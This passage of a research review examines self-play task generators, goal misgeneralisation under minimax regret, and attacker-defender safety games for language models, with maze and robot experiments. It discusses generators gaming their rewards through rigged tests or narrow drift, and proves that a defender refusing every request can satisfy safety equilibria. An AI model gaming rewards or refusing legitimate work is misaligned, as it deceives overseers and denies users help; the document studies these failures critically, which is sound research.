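The learner does get better at multiplication here. Wei and colleagues argue that it can't keep improving at any one task forever, so learning eventually stops while the generator keeps earning the maximum reward. The learner could take a long time to reach that limit on some skills, but a developer who wanted a generally capable model would have a problem well before then.

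*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models that train by proving theorems. Chen and Li represent theorems as points in a graph and link those that are similarly hard for every model of a given kind. Under their assumptions, the number of theorems the learner can prove grows exponentially with each round of training. But the new theorems may all be closely related, such as increasingly complicated arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within a few links of those the learner can already prove. Two learners that can each prove six theorems may differ greatly on this count if one learner's theorems all come from the same cluster and the other's come from two.

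### Which strategies could a real generator find?

| Strategy | What the generator must control | Works with fixed tests? | What the learner gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test that passes at random | The tests | No | Nothing |
| Test that depends on the exact text of the code | The tests | No | Nothing useful on other tasks |
| Random fault in scrambled code | The program | Yes | Nothing, if the scrambling is good enough |
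| One skill made steadily harder | The size or obscurity of the task | Yes | That skill, up to a limit |
| Chain of medium tasks | The number of parts | Yes | Reliability on those parts |

The bug-planting system leaves the generator some of this freedom. The test files must come from the original software, and the system restores them before grading, but the generator writes the script that runs them and the code that reads the results. One consistency check restores the changed files one at a time and rejects the bug unless each restoration makes at least one failing test pass. This should make scrambling harder, because the generator can't simply scramble files unrelated to the fault.

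Wei and colleagues doubt that models will find the dominant strategies in practice. They suggest that a generator unaware of its own training set-up might not devise them even if it were superintelligent. Their experiments offer another reason for doubt, because the learner did almost as well when they rewarded the generator only for passing the consistency checks as it did with the full reward. They suspect that the generator learns too little about what made a bug hard from one noisy number per bug. With 8 attempts and a true success rate of 0.5, the observed rate has a standard deviation of about 0.18. But if the signal is too weak for the generator to learn to cheat, the generator can't learn much from it about choosing useful bugs either.

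The argument from awareness is more convincing for a rigged test than for tunnel vision, because a generator can drift towards a narrow kind of task through many small updates without representing the game it is in. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of drift in a long run on 3,323 theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The generator wrote practice problems related to theorems that the learner hadn't yet proved. When its reward depended only on the learner's success rate, over 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined alternatives with "or", compared with under 10% of the target theorems.

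The damage was fairly small in that version. The learner's long-run success rate on the target theorems, estimated from a fitted curve, was 65.5%, against 67.1% when a third model also scored each problem for relevance and clarity. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, so this 1.6-point gap is only just large enough to take seriously. The result was much worse when the generator saw no target theorems and there was no scorer. The generator produced plenty of problems at a suitable difficulty, but the learner did no better than one trained without a generator.

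### What it costs to restrain the generator

Wei and colleagues recommend grounding the generator in large and varied real-world data, such as software repositories or documents. This gives it material that it wouldn't invent, but brings back some of the data collection that self-generated tasks were meant to avoid. Their own system needs every repository packaged with its dependencies so that the tests will run. Grounding also needs quality checks. In *SCOPE* (2026), a generator was supposed to write tasks based on documents, but without these checks it drifted to generic tasks unrelated to the documents.

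They also recommend limited self-play, which means keeping the generator close to its original instructions. It can still learn to pass the consistency checks and to judge difficulty roughly, but the curriculum adapts less. Bailey and colleagues tested the extreme case by freezing the generator, and the learner soon mastered the kinds of problem the generator could write. The frozen generator was better than none, but worse than the one that kept learning and exploited its reward by drifting into "or" statements.

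A developer who chooses something in between has to decide when to stop, and Wei and colleagues give no rule for this. A short trial could be misleading, because the collapse in the theorem experiment became obvious only after about 4 million generated answers.

Their remaining recommendation is to avoid training a model's natural language through self-play unless human language remains part of the training. They illustrate the risk with the Ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. A player trained only against copies of itself could learn to accept any positive offer, whereas people often reject offers they consider unfair. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests by training only on a generator's prompts might similarly become used to phrasing that no user would write. This precaution requires a continuing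 supply of human language. The bug-planting system avoids the issue by giving the learner tests instead of written bug reports.

Other researchers have changed the reward itself. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) raises the reward for rare kinds of question, but only if the success rate is between 0.5 and 0.9, so an unsolvable question earns nothing, however unusual it is. This method depends on a good measure of rarity, and *R-Diverse* (2026) warns that questions that look different may exercise the same skill.

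In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the learner on a batch of generated questions and reward the generator for the copy's improvement on real problems that the learner previously couldn't solve. A coin-toss task should earn nothing on average, and questions that practise a single skill stop earning reward once further practice no longer helps with the real problems. Generators trained this way kept the variety of the original model's questions, whereas those rewarded for learnability lost about 70% of it. The drawback is the computation needed for the extra training runs. In *CompassPlay*'s (2026) reimplementation, each generator update required 16 of them.

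*CompassPlay* replaces these runs with an estimate. It calculates how a generated task would change the learner's parameters and rewards the generator when that change points in the same direction as the change from training on a set of reference problems. This worked in a coding experiment where the generator never saw the reference problems. In a theorem experiment, the generator's prompt included the reference theorem, and by the 75th round 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies of it. The fix was to multiply the reward by a measure of how much each task's wording differed from the reference.

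## Theory: what has been proved about learned goals and safe answers

A learner can acquire the wrong goal even when the generator supplies solvable, useful levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen with training on a fixed distribution, but not with minimax regret under some demanding conditions. For language models, Liu and colleagues prove that in a game between an attacker and a defender, the defender gives only safe answers at equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than it seems, because a defender that refuses every request can satisfy it.

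### Levels that separate two goals

The theorems treat both the true goal and the proxy goal as reward functions. In the mouse's maze, the true goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the top-left corner. The training program never gives the proxy reward.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues sort levels by what happens to a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. A level is non-distinguishing if every such policy is also optimal for the true goal. This is the case when the cheese lies in the corner, since the shortest route to one is the shortest route to the other. A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy π that is optimal for the proxy has

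U_θ(π*_θ) − U_θ(π) > C

where both returns count the true reward. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse can run to the corner and sit there until time runs out. It collects the whole proxy reward and none of the true one.

The definition needs the words "at least one" because a proxy can have several optimal policies. Another mouse might visit the corner and then walk on to the cheese. It does just as well under the proxy and loses only a little time under the true goal, but the level still counts as distinguishing because of the first mouse. If walls block every path to the cheese, every policy earns 0 under the true goal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

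The theorems concern a shift in how common distinguishing levels are, from a share α in training to a larger share β in deployment. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1. All other levels are non-distinguishing, so the definition excludes levels where pursuing the proxy loses some true reward, but no more than C.

### How a corner-seeking mouse passes its training

Domain randomisation trains a policy to maximise average return on a fixed distribution. Training never quite reaches the maximum, so let ε be the largest shortfall a developer would accept. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α is no larger than ε, then some policy passes training even though, in deployment, it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best true return by more than βC.

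Suppose that 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing. Reaching the cheese earns 1, missing it earns 0, and the developer tolerates a shortfall of 0.02.

| Policy | Average return in training | Average return in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 |
| Goes to the corner | 0.99 | 0 |
| Lowest return the developer accepts | 0.98 | – |

The corner-seeking mouse loses only 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, but loses everything in deployment. The proof uses the same arithmetic with variables in place of the numbers.

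Training more thoroughly would reduce ε, but this only gradually reduces the possible loss on the distinguishing levels. With a tolerance of 0.005, the corner-seeking mouse fails because it loses 0.01, but a mouse that runs to the empty corner in half of the distinguishing levels loses 0.005 and passes. In general, a mouse that plays the other levels perfectly can lose an average of up to ε/α on the distinguishing ones, so the rarer they are, the smaller ε has to be.

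The theorem proves that a bad policy can pass, but the cheese-seeking mouse passes too, and the theorem doesn't show how likely training is to produce the bad policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly leave out inductive bias, the tendency of a network to learn some policies more readily than others, so gridworld tests are needed to estimate that likelihood.

Prompts could separate two goals in the same way. "Refuse whatever sounds dangerous" is a plausible proxy for "refuse whatever is dangerous", and the two agree on most requests. If they disagree on only 1% of training prompts, a model that reacts to alarming words will do almost as well in training as one that follows the intended goal. Prompts on which they disagree will become much more common once attackers start disguising their requests.

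### Why minimax regret rules this mouse out

If a generator chooses the levels after seeing the policy, it puts all its weight on distinguishing levels, because the corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 on those levels and 0 on the others. The mouse's worst-case regret is then 1, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

The second theorem covers every policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of W, the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve. On any deployment distribution in the level space, such a policy earns within ε of the best possible return.

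1. The policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret, because the generator could have chosen the deployment distribution itself.
2. Its worst-case regret is at most W + ε.
3. The learner sees the whole level, so a single policy can play every level perfectly, and W is 0.

The bound no longer depends on the share α, so it doesn't matter how rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training distribution. It doesn't depend on the proxy either, so a developer doesn't need to know which wrong goal to worry about. The result holds for all of them, and for incompetence as well. Because the generator can put all its weight on one level, the bound also applies to each level separately. If the mouse gets either 1 or 0, it can miss the cheese at most 2% of the time on any single maze.

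Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible distribution must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum. Another training method might find such a policy, but no policy with worst-case regret above that bound is safe against every shift. This is a reason to use minimax regret when developers don't know the deployment distribution and so can't train on it directly.

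### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem applies only if deployment stays inside the level space. If the generator can place cheese only in the left half of the maze, the theorem doesn't cover cheese on the right. Likewise, a generator that writes single messages doesn't cover a long conversation in which the model reads files. If every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, a generator can't find one where the corner-seeking mouse has regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that such cases need other methods, and cite work on agents that recognise an unfamiliar situation and ask an expert.

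The reward also has to be right on the rare levels, and the paper acknowledges that rewards are often wrong in such cases. Suppose that on 1% of levels, a bug in the reward code rewards the mouse for going to the corner and gives it nothing for the cheese. Under domain randomisation, a cheese-seeking mouse loses only 0.01 on average and passes, so the bug may do no damage. Under minimax regret, the same mouse has a regret of 1 on the faulty levels. The generator therefore favours those levels, as it would favour cases that a judge gets wrong, and training removes the behaviour the developer wanted. This condition seems more worrying than the others when the reward comes from a language model judge instead of a few lines of maze code.

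Finally, both the learner and the generator must be close to optimal. The regret ceiling for an imperfect learner and generator, ε + δ, carries over directly, so the policy's deployment return is within ε + δ of the best possible. A second version of the bound assumes that the generator answers every policy with levels whose regret is within η of the maximum, which puts the policy within ε + η of the best return. If the generator never finds a distinguishing level, it misses a regret of 1 when it faces the corner-seeking mouse, so η is 1. The bound is then 1.02, which guarantees nothing because returns range from 0 to 1.

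A generator that does find these levels may do much better than the general bound suggests. Suppose half of its levels are always the learner's worst level, the learner makes no mistakes on the other half, and the learner's average regret is at most 0.02. The generator can miss up to 0.5 of the regret, so the general bound on the learner's worst-level regret is 0.52. But because the worst level makes up half of the levels, the learner's regret on it can't exceed 0.04.

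The same division shows roughly how much a generator has to raise the share of distinguishing levels. The figures below assume an average shortfall of 0.02 and perfect play on all other levels.

| Share of distinguishing levels in the curriculum | Greatest average loss on those levels |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 (everything) |
| 2% | 1 (everything) |
| 10% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.02 |

Most of the benefit comes well before the generator is perfect, so in practice it matters most whether the generator can raise the share from 1% to 10% or more. These are averages over the distinguishing levels that the generator finds. If it finds levels with cheese near the corner but none with cheese at the far end of the maze, the learner may still fail when the cheese is at the far end.

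### When the learner can't see the whole level

Step 3 of the proof fails in cases like the T-maze, where W is above 0 and regret can stagnate there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case. The policy's shortfall is at most ε + g, where

g = W − (the lowest average regret that any policy can have in deployment)

and the learner competes only with policies that have the same limited view.

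Suppose the level space contains a few ambiguous levels with an irreducible regret of 0.3, and these levels set W. If the mouse is deployed in ordinary mazes, where a good policy could have no regret, g is 0.3 and the mouse may lose up to 0.32. If each maze returns either 1 or 0, the mouse could run to the empty corner about a third of the time and still meet the bound. If deployment consisted entirely of the ambiguous levels, g would be 0 and the bound would return to 0.02, so the guarantee is weakest where the learner could have done well.

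This is probably the version that matters for language models, which receive a request but not the intention behind it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest the repeated regret game of Beukman and colleagues as a possible remedy, though it has the practical difficulties already described.

### The same mouse under worst-case return

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show in an appendix that a generator that minimises return may not catch the corner-seeking mouse, even though the mouse earns nothing on distinguishing levels. They call this objective maximin expected value; it is the minimax objective from the earlier sections.

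Let m be the best possible return on the least rewarding level. No policy can have a worst-case return above m, so every policy that earns at least m on every level is optimal under this objective. One such policy earns as little on the deployment levels as is possible without dropping below m. If even one maze in the level space has the cheese walled off, m is 0, and both the corner-seeking mouse and a mouse that never moves are optimal.

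The result depends on such a level existing. If the least rewarding maze were the 200-step one, where the best return is 0.28, the corner-seeking mouse would still fail because it earns 0 on distinguishing levels. But a mouse that earned 0.28 on a short maze where the best return is 0.91 would pass. Minimax return can exclude a wrong goal only if pursuing it earns less, on some level, than the best return on the least rewarding level.

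### The safety theorem for an attacker and a defender

The theorem of Liu and colleagues uses this objective, with the attacker as generator, the defender as learner and a reward model's score as the return:

min over attackers, max over defenders, of the average score r(prompt, answer)

An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe one scores between 0 and 1 depending on its quality. The proof assumes that refusing any prompt scores 0, because a refusal is safe but unhelpful. The theorem states that at an equilibrium, no answer to any prompt scores below 0.

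1. Suppose some prompt does draw an answer that scores −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time. At equilibrium it can't improve on its present choice, so the defender's average score must already be −1.
3. The defender could refuse everything and score 0. It would gain by switching, so this wasn't an equilibrium.

The conclusion also covers prompts the attacker never sends, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that did more damage. That makes it much stronger than a good score on a list of known attacks.

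*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the defender samples its answers, the equilibrium guarantee still applies only to average scores. Suppose the average score at equilibrium is 0, and the attacker never sends a certain prompt. The defender could answer that prompt with a response worth 0.5 70% of the time and a harmful one worth −1 the other 30%. The average is 0.05, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the equilibrium holds despite the harmful answers. On prompts the attacker does send, the defender would raise its score by dropping the harmful answers.

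### A defender that refuses everything

Using return instead of regret creates another gap. The derivation here is not in the paper by Liu and colleagues, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose that no answer to one prompt scores above 0, which could be true of an openly harmful request if refusal is the best available reply. Suppose also that the attacker always sends that prompt and the defender refuses everything.

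The defender scores 0 and can't do better, because no answer to this prompt scores higher. The attacker can't do better either, since the defender would refuse any other prompt too and score 0 again. This is therefore an equilibrium, and it fully satisfies the theorem even though the model is useless.

Blanket refusal is an equilibrium if and only if at least one prompt has no answer that scores above 0. If every prompt has such an answer, the defender can gain by answering, whichever prompt the attacker sends.

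Measuring regret would distinguish the useless defender from a good one. If the best answer to a harmless question scores 0.8, a defender that refuses to answer has a regret of 0.8 on that question and 0 on the openly harmful request. A generator that maximizes regret would therefore send the harmless question, but it would need an estimate of the best achievable score, which the attacker-defender game doesn't provide.

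*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for conversations of several turns. In its safety game, all users are malicious, and the defender gets −1 for a harmful conversation and 0 otherwise. As long as refusing throughout can't itself cause harm, a defender that always refuses is optimal and forms an equilibrium with any attacker. The derivation above reaches the same outcome even though its game rewards helpful answers.

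As a remedy, La Malfa and colleagues propose choosing, from the defenders that never fail, the one with the highest worst-case helpfulness to harmless users. This is an improvement, but it still judges defenders by their worst-case return. If there is one harmless user whom none of these defenders can help, they all have a worst-case helpfulness of 0, and a defender that always refuses is tied for best. The proposal needs additional assumptions to exclude such cases.

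### The rewards used in practice

The system that Liu and colleagues actually train also rewards the defender for refusing the right prompts, so a refusal doesn't always score 0. *MAGIC* does the same, with a weight of 1 on harmlessness and 0.5 on correct refusal, which gives the defender these scores.

| Prompt | Refusal | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
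| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Refusal never scores below 0 here, so the short proof still works. If both weights were 1, though, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt would score 0 and count as safe under the theorem.

These rewards make blanket refusal much harder to sustain. If a defender refused everything, the attacker would send only harmless prompts, and the defender would gain a full point by answering them. The exception is a prompt that the judge labels harmless while marking every substantive answer to it as harmful. The defender's best reply to that prompt is a refusal, which scores 0.5. If the attacker always sends it, a defender that refuses everything is again in equilibrium, because no other prompt brings its score below 0.5.

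That assumes the attacker can choose any prompt. In training, the attacker has to rewrite the seed requests it receives and is rewarded for preserving their intent. One badly judged prompt wouldn't be enough, because every harmless seed would need a rewrite with the same defect. The seeds therefore give some protection that the theorem doesn't cover.

In an appendix on the theorem's scope, Liu and colleagues state that it describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training reaches one. The extra rewards for following the required format and preserving the seed's intent break the zero-sum structure, so the authors treat these requirements as constraints on which policies each side may use, and argue that the theorem then applies "verbatim". Training replaces the constraints with penalties, and they argue that large enough penalties keep the result close to the constrained equilibrium.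 They don't calculate how large the penalties must be or how close the result would be.

The proof for the constrained game has a gap, because step 3 relies on a defender that refuses everything and one of the constraints forbids refusing harmless prompts. The proof could instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and gives acceptable answers to harmless ones, but such a defender exists only if every harmless prompt has an answer the judge accepts. The defender may not refuse the badly judged prompt described above, and any answer it gives scores below 0. This prompt, which permits blanket refusal in the unconstrained game, therefore makes the safety guarantee false in the constrained game.

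### Requiring the best answer to every prompt

Wen and colleagues prove a stronger theorem by switching to subgame-perfect equilibrium. They treat the game as sequential, with the defender moving after it sees the prompt. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

A defender that responds as well as possible gives only top-scoring answers, since mixing in a worse one would lower its average score. If each prompt has a refusal or other fallback that scores at least 0, the top score can't be lower than that, so every answer the defender gives scores at least 0. This rules out the 30% of harmful answers in the earlier example, and it rules out blanket refusal wherever the judge scores some other answer higher.

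The improvement comes from a much stronger premise. The proof uses only the defender's half of the equilibrium, so the result holds for any attacker, or for none. In effect, the theorem shows that a defender which always gives the answer the judge scores highest never gives one the judge scores below 0. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that large language models generally can't reach an exact equilibrium, and they approximate it by training the two sides in turn. The defender then trains only on prompts that the attacker writes, and its answers to other prompts depend on how well that training generalises.

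## Maze and control experiments: solvable levels, regret estimates and transfer

The theoretical guarantees require an equilibrium and exact regret, but few experiments meet either condition. Researchers have therefore tested whether approximate regret is enough to stop a generator from producing unsolvable levels, and whether the learner then performs well on levels it has never seen. Most of these experiments use small grid mazes, but some use simulated robots, racing cars or a video game.

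### PAIRED against a minimax generator

Dennis and colleagues call their training loop Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). It uses the antagonist's best score in place of the best possible return. The generator sees the whole grid as it builds, but the learner and the antagonist see only a small patch, so their networks need some memory of where they have been.

For comparison, Dennis and colleagues ran the same generator without the antagonist, as a minimax generator. They also ran a version that drew the minimax generator and its learner from populations, and a domain randomisation baseline.

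PAIRED's mazes began with few walls and short routes, and the routes grew longer as the learners improved. Learners trained with the minimax generator and learners trained with domain randomisation ended up solving mazes of about the same length, and using populations made little difference.

The test mazes had layouts that the learners hadn't trained on. Every method did well on the two easiest, which only changed the number of blocks, although minimax was clearly worse on the one with 50 blocks. The methods' results differed much more on two of the harder mazes, which a person had designed.

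| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from ten attempts by each of five trained learners, so 18% is nine successes out of 50. The ranking is fairly convincing, but the exact rates are not reliable. PAIRED still failed most of the time.

The clearest evidence against minimax comes from a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop while the generator applies extra forces to its joints. For the first 300 rounds, Dennis and colleagues capped these forces at a share of the robot's own strength, raising the cap from 10% to 100%. Once they lifted the cap, the minimax generator made the task unsolvable, and the learner's reward dropped to zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's generator kept the task solvable without a cap, and its learner coped better when the researchers changed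 the robot's mass and friction.

### Choosing from random levels

PAIRED's generator has to learn how to build levels, which is slow. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduces robust prioritised level replay, which replaces the generator with a random level builder and a store of useful levels.

1. The training program decides at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
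2. If it tries a new level, it builds one at random and the learner attempts it, but the program doesn't update the learner.
3. If it replays a level, it favours those with high estimated regret. The learner attempts the level, and the program updates the learner's policy.
4. In both cases, the program estimates the learner's regret on the level and uses the estimate to decide whether the level belongs in the store.

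An earlier version of level replay also trained the learner on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues show that this weakens the guarantee, because the learner's worst-case regret at equilibrium can be up to 2(1 − p) above the minimum, where returns lie between 0 and 1 and p is the share of training levels that come from a regret-maximising generator. When p is 0.5, the bound is 1, which is the largest regret possible, so it guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels restores the guarantee, but the learner gets fewer updates from the same number of attempts.

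In mazes, the robust version beat both the earlier version and domain randomisation when all three had the same number of updates. The difference was statistically significant across the test mazes as a group. Both replay methods also did better well before 250 million training steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion.

The second experiment used a racing game. The random builder drew each track as a curve with up to 12 control points. The tests used copies of 20 Formula One circuits, which are too complex to draw with 12 points. Robust replay did better than the earlier version despite training on half as much data. Domain randomisation did moderately well, partly because random curves sometimes include hairpin bends and partly because the game gives rewards all along the track.

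PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation on this driving task. Its generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the tracks became simpler as training went on. By the end, the learner drove badly even on simple tracks. A gap between two learners' scores can come from a difference in driving style, and practice on such tracks doesn't necessarily make the learner any better. Adding level replay to PAIRED helped a lot, but the combination still did worse than domain randomisation.

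### Two regret estimates and their errors

Replay methods have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the learner's own results. Both common estimates use a value function V, a network trained alongside the policy to predict from the learner's observations how much more reward the learner will collect.

*Positive value loss* measures how often and by how much the learner does better than predicted:

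(1/T) Σ_t max(A_t, 0)

where T is the number of steps in the attempt, and A_t is a weighted sum of the prediction errors from step t onwards. A_t is positive when things turn out better than V predicted, and the formula counts negative values as 0.

*Maximum Monte Carlo* compares the prediction with the best return that the learner has ever earned on the level:

(1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V(o_t))

where R_max is that best return and o_t is what the learner observes at step t.

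Suppose four mazes look the same at the start, so V predicts a return of 0.5 for each. Reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses only this first prediction and averages positive value loss over many attempts.

| Maze | True regret | Positive value loss | Maximum Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Solvable, but never yet solved | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 |
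| Solved half the time | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Always solved | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both estimates meet the most important requirement, keeping the sealed maze out of the store. But they score the unsolved maze no higher than the sealed one, although the unsolved maze has the highest true regret of the four. The maze that the learner always solves gets a high score because V underestimates the learner's return. Positive value loss even ranks it above the maze that the learner solves half the time.

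More accurate predictions would fix the last row but not the second. Jiang and colleagues point out that positive value loss depends on the learner's current policy, which may be poor. If the learner always takes a slow route and V correctly predicts the slow return, the estimate is 0 even though a faster route exists. Maximum Monte Carlo reduces this bias by using the return from the learner's best attempt, but it can't account for a route the learner has never found.

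### Editing the levels that work

Building levels at random is inefficient when useful levels are rare. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) extends robust replay with ACCEL, which edits levels that have already proved useful.

1. The store starts with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. The learner trains on a stored level with high estimated regret.
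3. The program makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall or moving the goal.
4. The learner attempts the edited level without an update, and the program estimates its regret with positive value loss.
5. If the estimate is high enough, the edited level joins the store and can be edited again later.

ACCEL assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This isn't always true, because one extra wall can make a maze unsolvable, but step 5 should reject most of the failures. Small edits can also be useful because they change what the learner has to do. In one family of edited mazes, the opening views looked similar, but the learner had to explore in different directions to find the goal.

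On the usual test mazes, ACCEL's average success rate was close to 100%, while robust replay's was below 80%. These averages exclude the best and worst quarters of the results. Parker-Holder and colleagues then tested the same learners on 51-by-51-square mazes, far larger than any in training. ACCEL solved 53% and robust replay 25%, while the other methods failed.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also trained a simulated two-legged walker on terrain with up to eight adjustable settings. In the eight-setting version, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times as much as robust replay. Much of the randomly generated terrain was too hard to learn from, and they suspect that some learners learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling.

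A version with five settings gave these success rates on test terrain. ALP-GMM is an earlier method that chooses levels by how much the learner is improving on them.

| Terrain | ACCEL | Robust replay | ALP-GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 44% | 4% | 7% |
| Pits | 61% | 20% | 58% |
| Rough ground | 73% | 23% | 13% |
| Extreme mixture of all three | 12% | 1% | 2% |

ACCEL's lead over ALP-GMM on pits is within the margin of error, but its other leads are large. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL's two main components separately. Editing levels improved results in both mazes and walking, while starting with simple levels mattered more for walking than for mazes.

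### Do the scores track regret?

These results made regret estimates look more accurate than they are. Rutherford and colleagues tested the estimates on a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using distance sensors. For a learner trained with level replay, they collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those it never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and correlated slightly with p itself. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that mastered levels often scored as highly as useful ones.

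Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot with such a limited view can't predict its return accurately. The last row of the table of four mazes shows this error. They also looked at what the methods had stored throughout training.

| Levels | Average learnability (maximum 0.25) | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.01 | 69% |
| Level replay, positive value loss | 0.01 | 85% |
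| Level replay, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.01 | 94% |
| ACCEL, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.01 | 97% |
| Chosen directly for learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The levels in the regret-based stores were hardly more learnable than a random sample, and the learner could already solve most of them. The rows come from different learners, which could explain small differences but not one as large as that between 0.02 and 0.22.

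Their alternative, *sampling for learnability*, is simpler. The program builds about 5,000 random levels, runs the learner on them without updating it, and stores the levels with the highest p(1 − p). The learner trains on these, sometimes mixed with random levels, for about 50 updates before the program builds a new batch.

Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 random solvable levels and found the ones on which each learner did worst. They then ran each learner again on its own worst levels, so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't affect its score. In single-robot navigation, sampling for learnability clearly beat domain randomisation on these levels, but the two were about equal on average over all 10,000. In mazes, sampling for learnability again did better on the worst levels, while most methods did about equally well on a standard set of mazes designed by people. With several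 robots moving at once, the regret-based methods did not beat domain randomisation, and sampling for learnability beat every method.

Two further tests suggest that regret was a sound objective but was poorly estimated. First, Rutherford and colleagues restricted training to solvable levels and scored each one by 1 − p, which is close to true regret when a level has only two outcomes. This did as well as sampling for learnability. When they also allowed unsolvable levels, the same score performed poorly, as expected, because it then amounts to the minimax objective. Second, they replaced maximum Monte Carlo with learnability in the existing replay methods, and the results improved.

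A cruder rule gave the same score to every level that the learner solved sometimes but not always. It did worse than p(1 − p) but still beat the regret-based methods in robot navigation and in XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with varying rules. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from dropping levels that the learner always or never solves.

The method needs a fast simulator. With the settings listed for robot navigation, choosing each batch takes 10 million simulated steps, while the learner trains for only about 6.6 million steps before the next batch. On Rutherford and colleagues' hardware, a full run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for domain randomisation and 84 for robust replay. These relative run times would be very different if each attempt were a long answer from a language model.

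### ReMiDi and ordinary regret training

Even when regret is measured accurately, the generator can get stuck on levels that the learner can't tell apart but that need different actions. Beukman and colleagues tested ReMiDi, their approximation of the repeated regret game, against robust replay that used exact regret, so poor estimates can't explain the results.

1. The program runs robust replay for a fixed time and keeps the resulting store of levels.
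2. It starts a new store and rejects any level on which the learner's whole experience would match its experience on a level in an earlier store.
3. It trains the learner on the new store, but updates only the parts of each attempt that the learner could distinguish from earlier levels.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

ReMiDi preserves earlier behaviour only approximately, because all rounds share one network and an update for a new maze can change what the learner does in an old one.

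When the generator could make both T-mazes and ordinary mazes, standard regret training used T-mazes almost exclusively, and its learner did poorly on unseen mazes. ReMiDi moved on from T-mazes after the first round, and its learner did better. In another experiment, the generator could blindfold the learner. Standard regret training again used mostly blindfolded levels, but its learner solved many of the test mazes, so regret stagnation doesn't always ruin a policy.

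A game with 64 levers shows a more complete failure. One lever is correct, and the generator decides whether to reveal which one. Guessing right earns 10 and guessing wrong loses 10 when the answer is hidden, but only 1 is at stake when it is visible. A learner that guesses at random on a hidden level has an expected return of

10 × (1/64 − 63/64) ≈ −9.7

and therefore a regret of about 19.7. Its regret on a visible level can't exceed 2, even if it always pulls the wrong lever, so a generator that maximises regret has no reason to reveal the answer. Both methods chose the correct hidden lever about once in 64 tries, which is the best possible rate. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's learner was always right, whereas the learner from ordinary regret training failed.

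The last experiment used four simulated robot bodies. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the generator disturbed its movements. On the others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table gives the average return for undisturbed walking.

| Body | ReMiDi | Ordinary regret training | Minimax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 257 | −50 | −49 |
| Half-cheetah | 321 | −19 | −16 |
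| Hopper | 193 | 67 | 86 |
| Walker | 344 | 126 | 148 |

Ordinary regret training and minimax both spent most of their time on the guessing levels, which Beukman and colleagues had included to produce stagnation.

### Better scores and a generator that converges

Researchers have since tried to improve both the scores and how the generator uses them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* proposes a regret estimate called maximised negative advantage and reports that it improved results for every environment-design method tested.

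Monette and colleagues tested their generator, which adjusts the probability of each level in a set and has a convergence guarantee. In small mazes, where they could calculate regret exactly, learners trained with their method using regret to score levels did much better on their worst levels than learners trained with any other method. This fits Rutherford and colleagues' finding that true regret is a good score when it is available.

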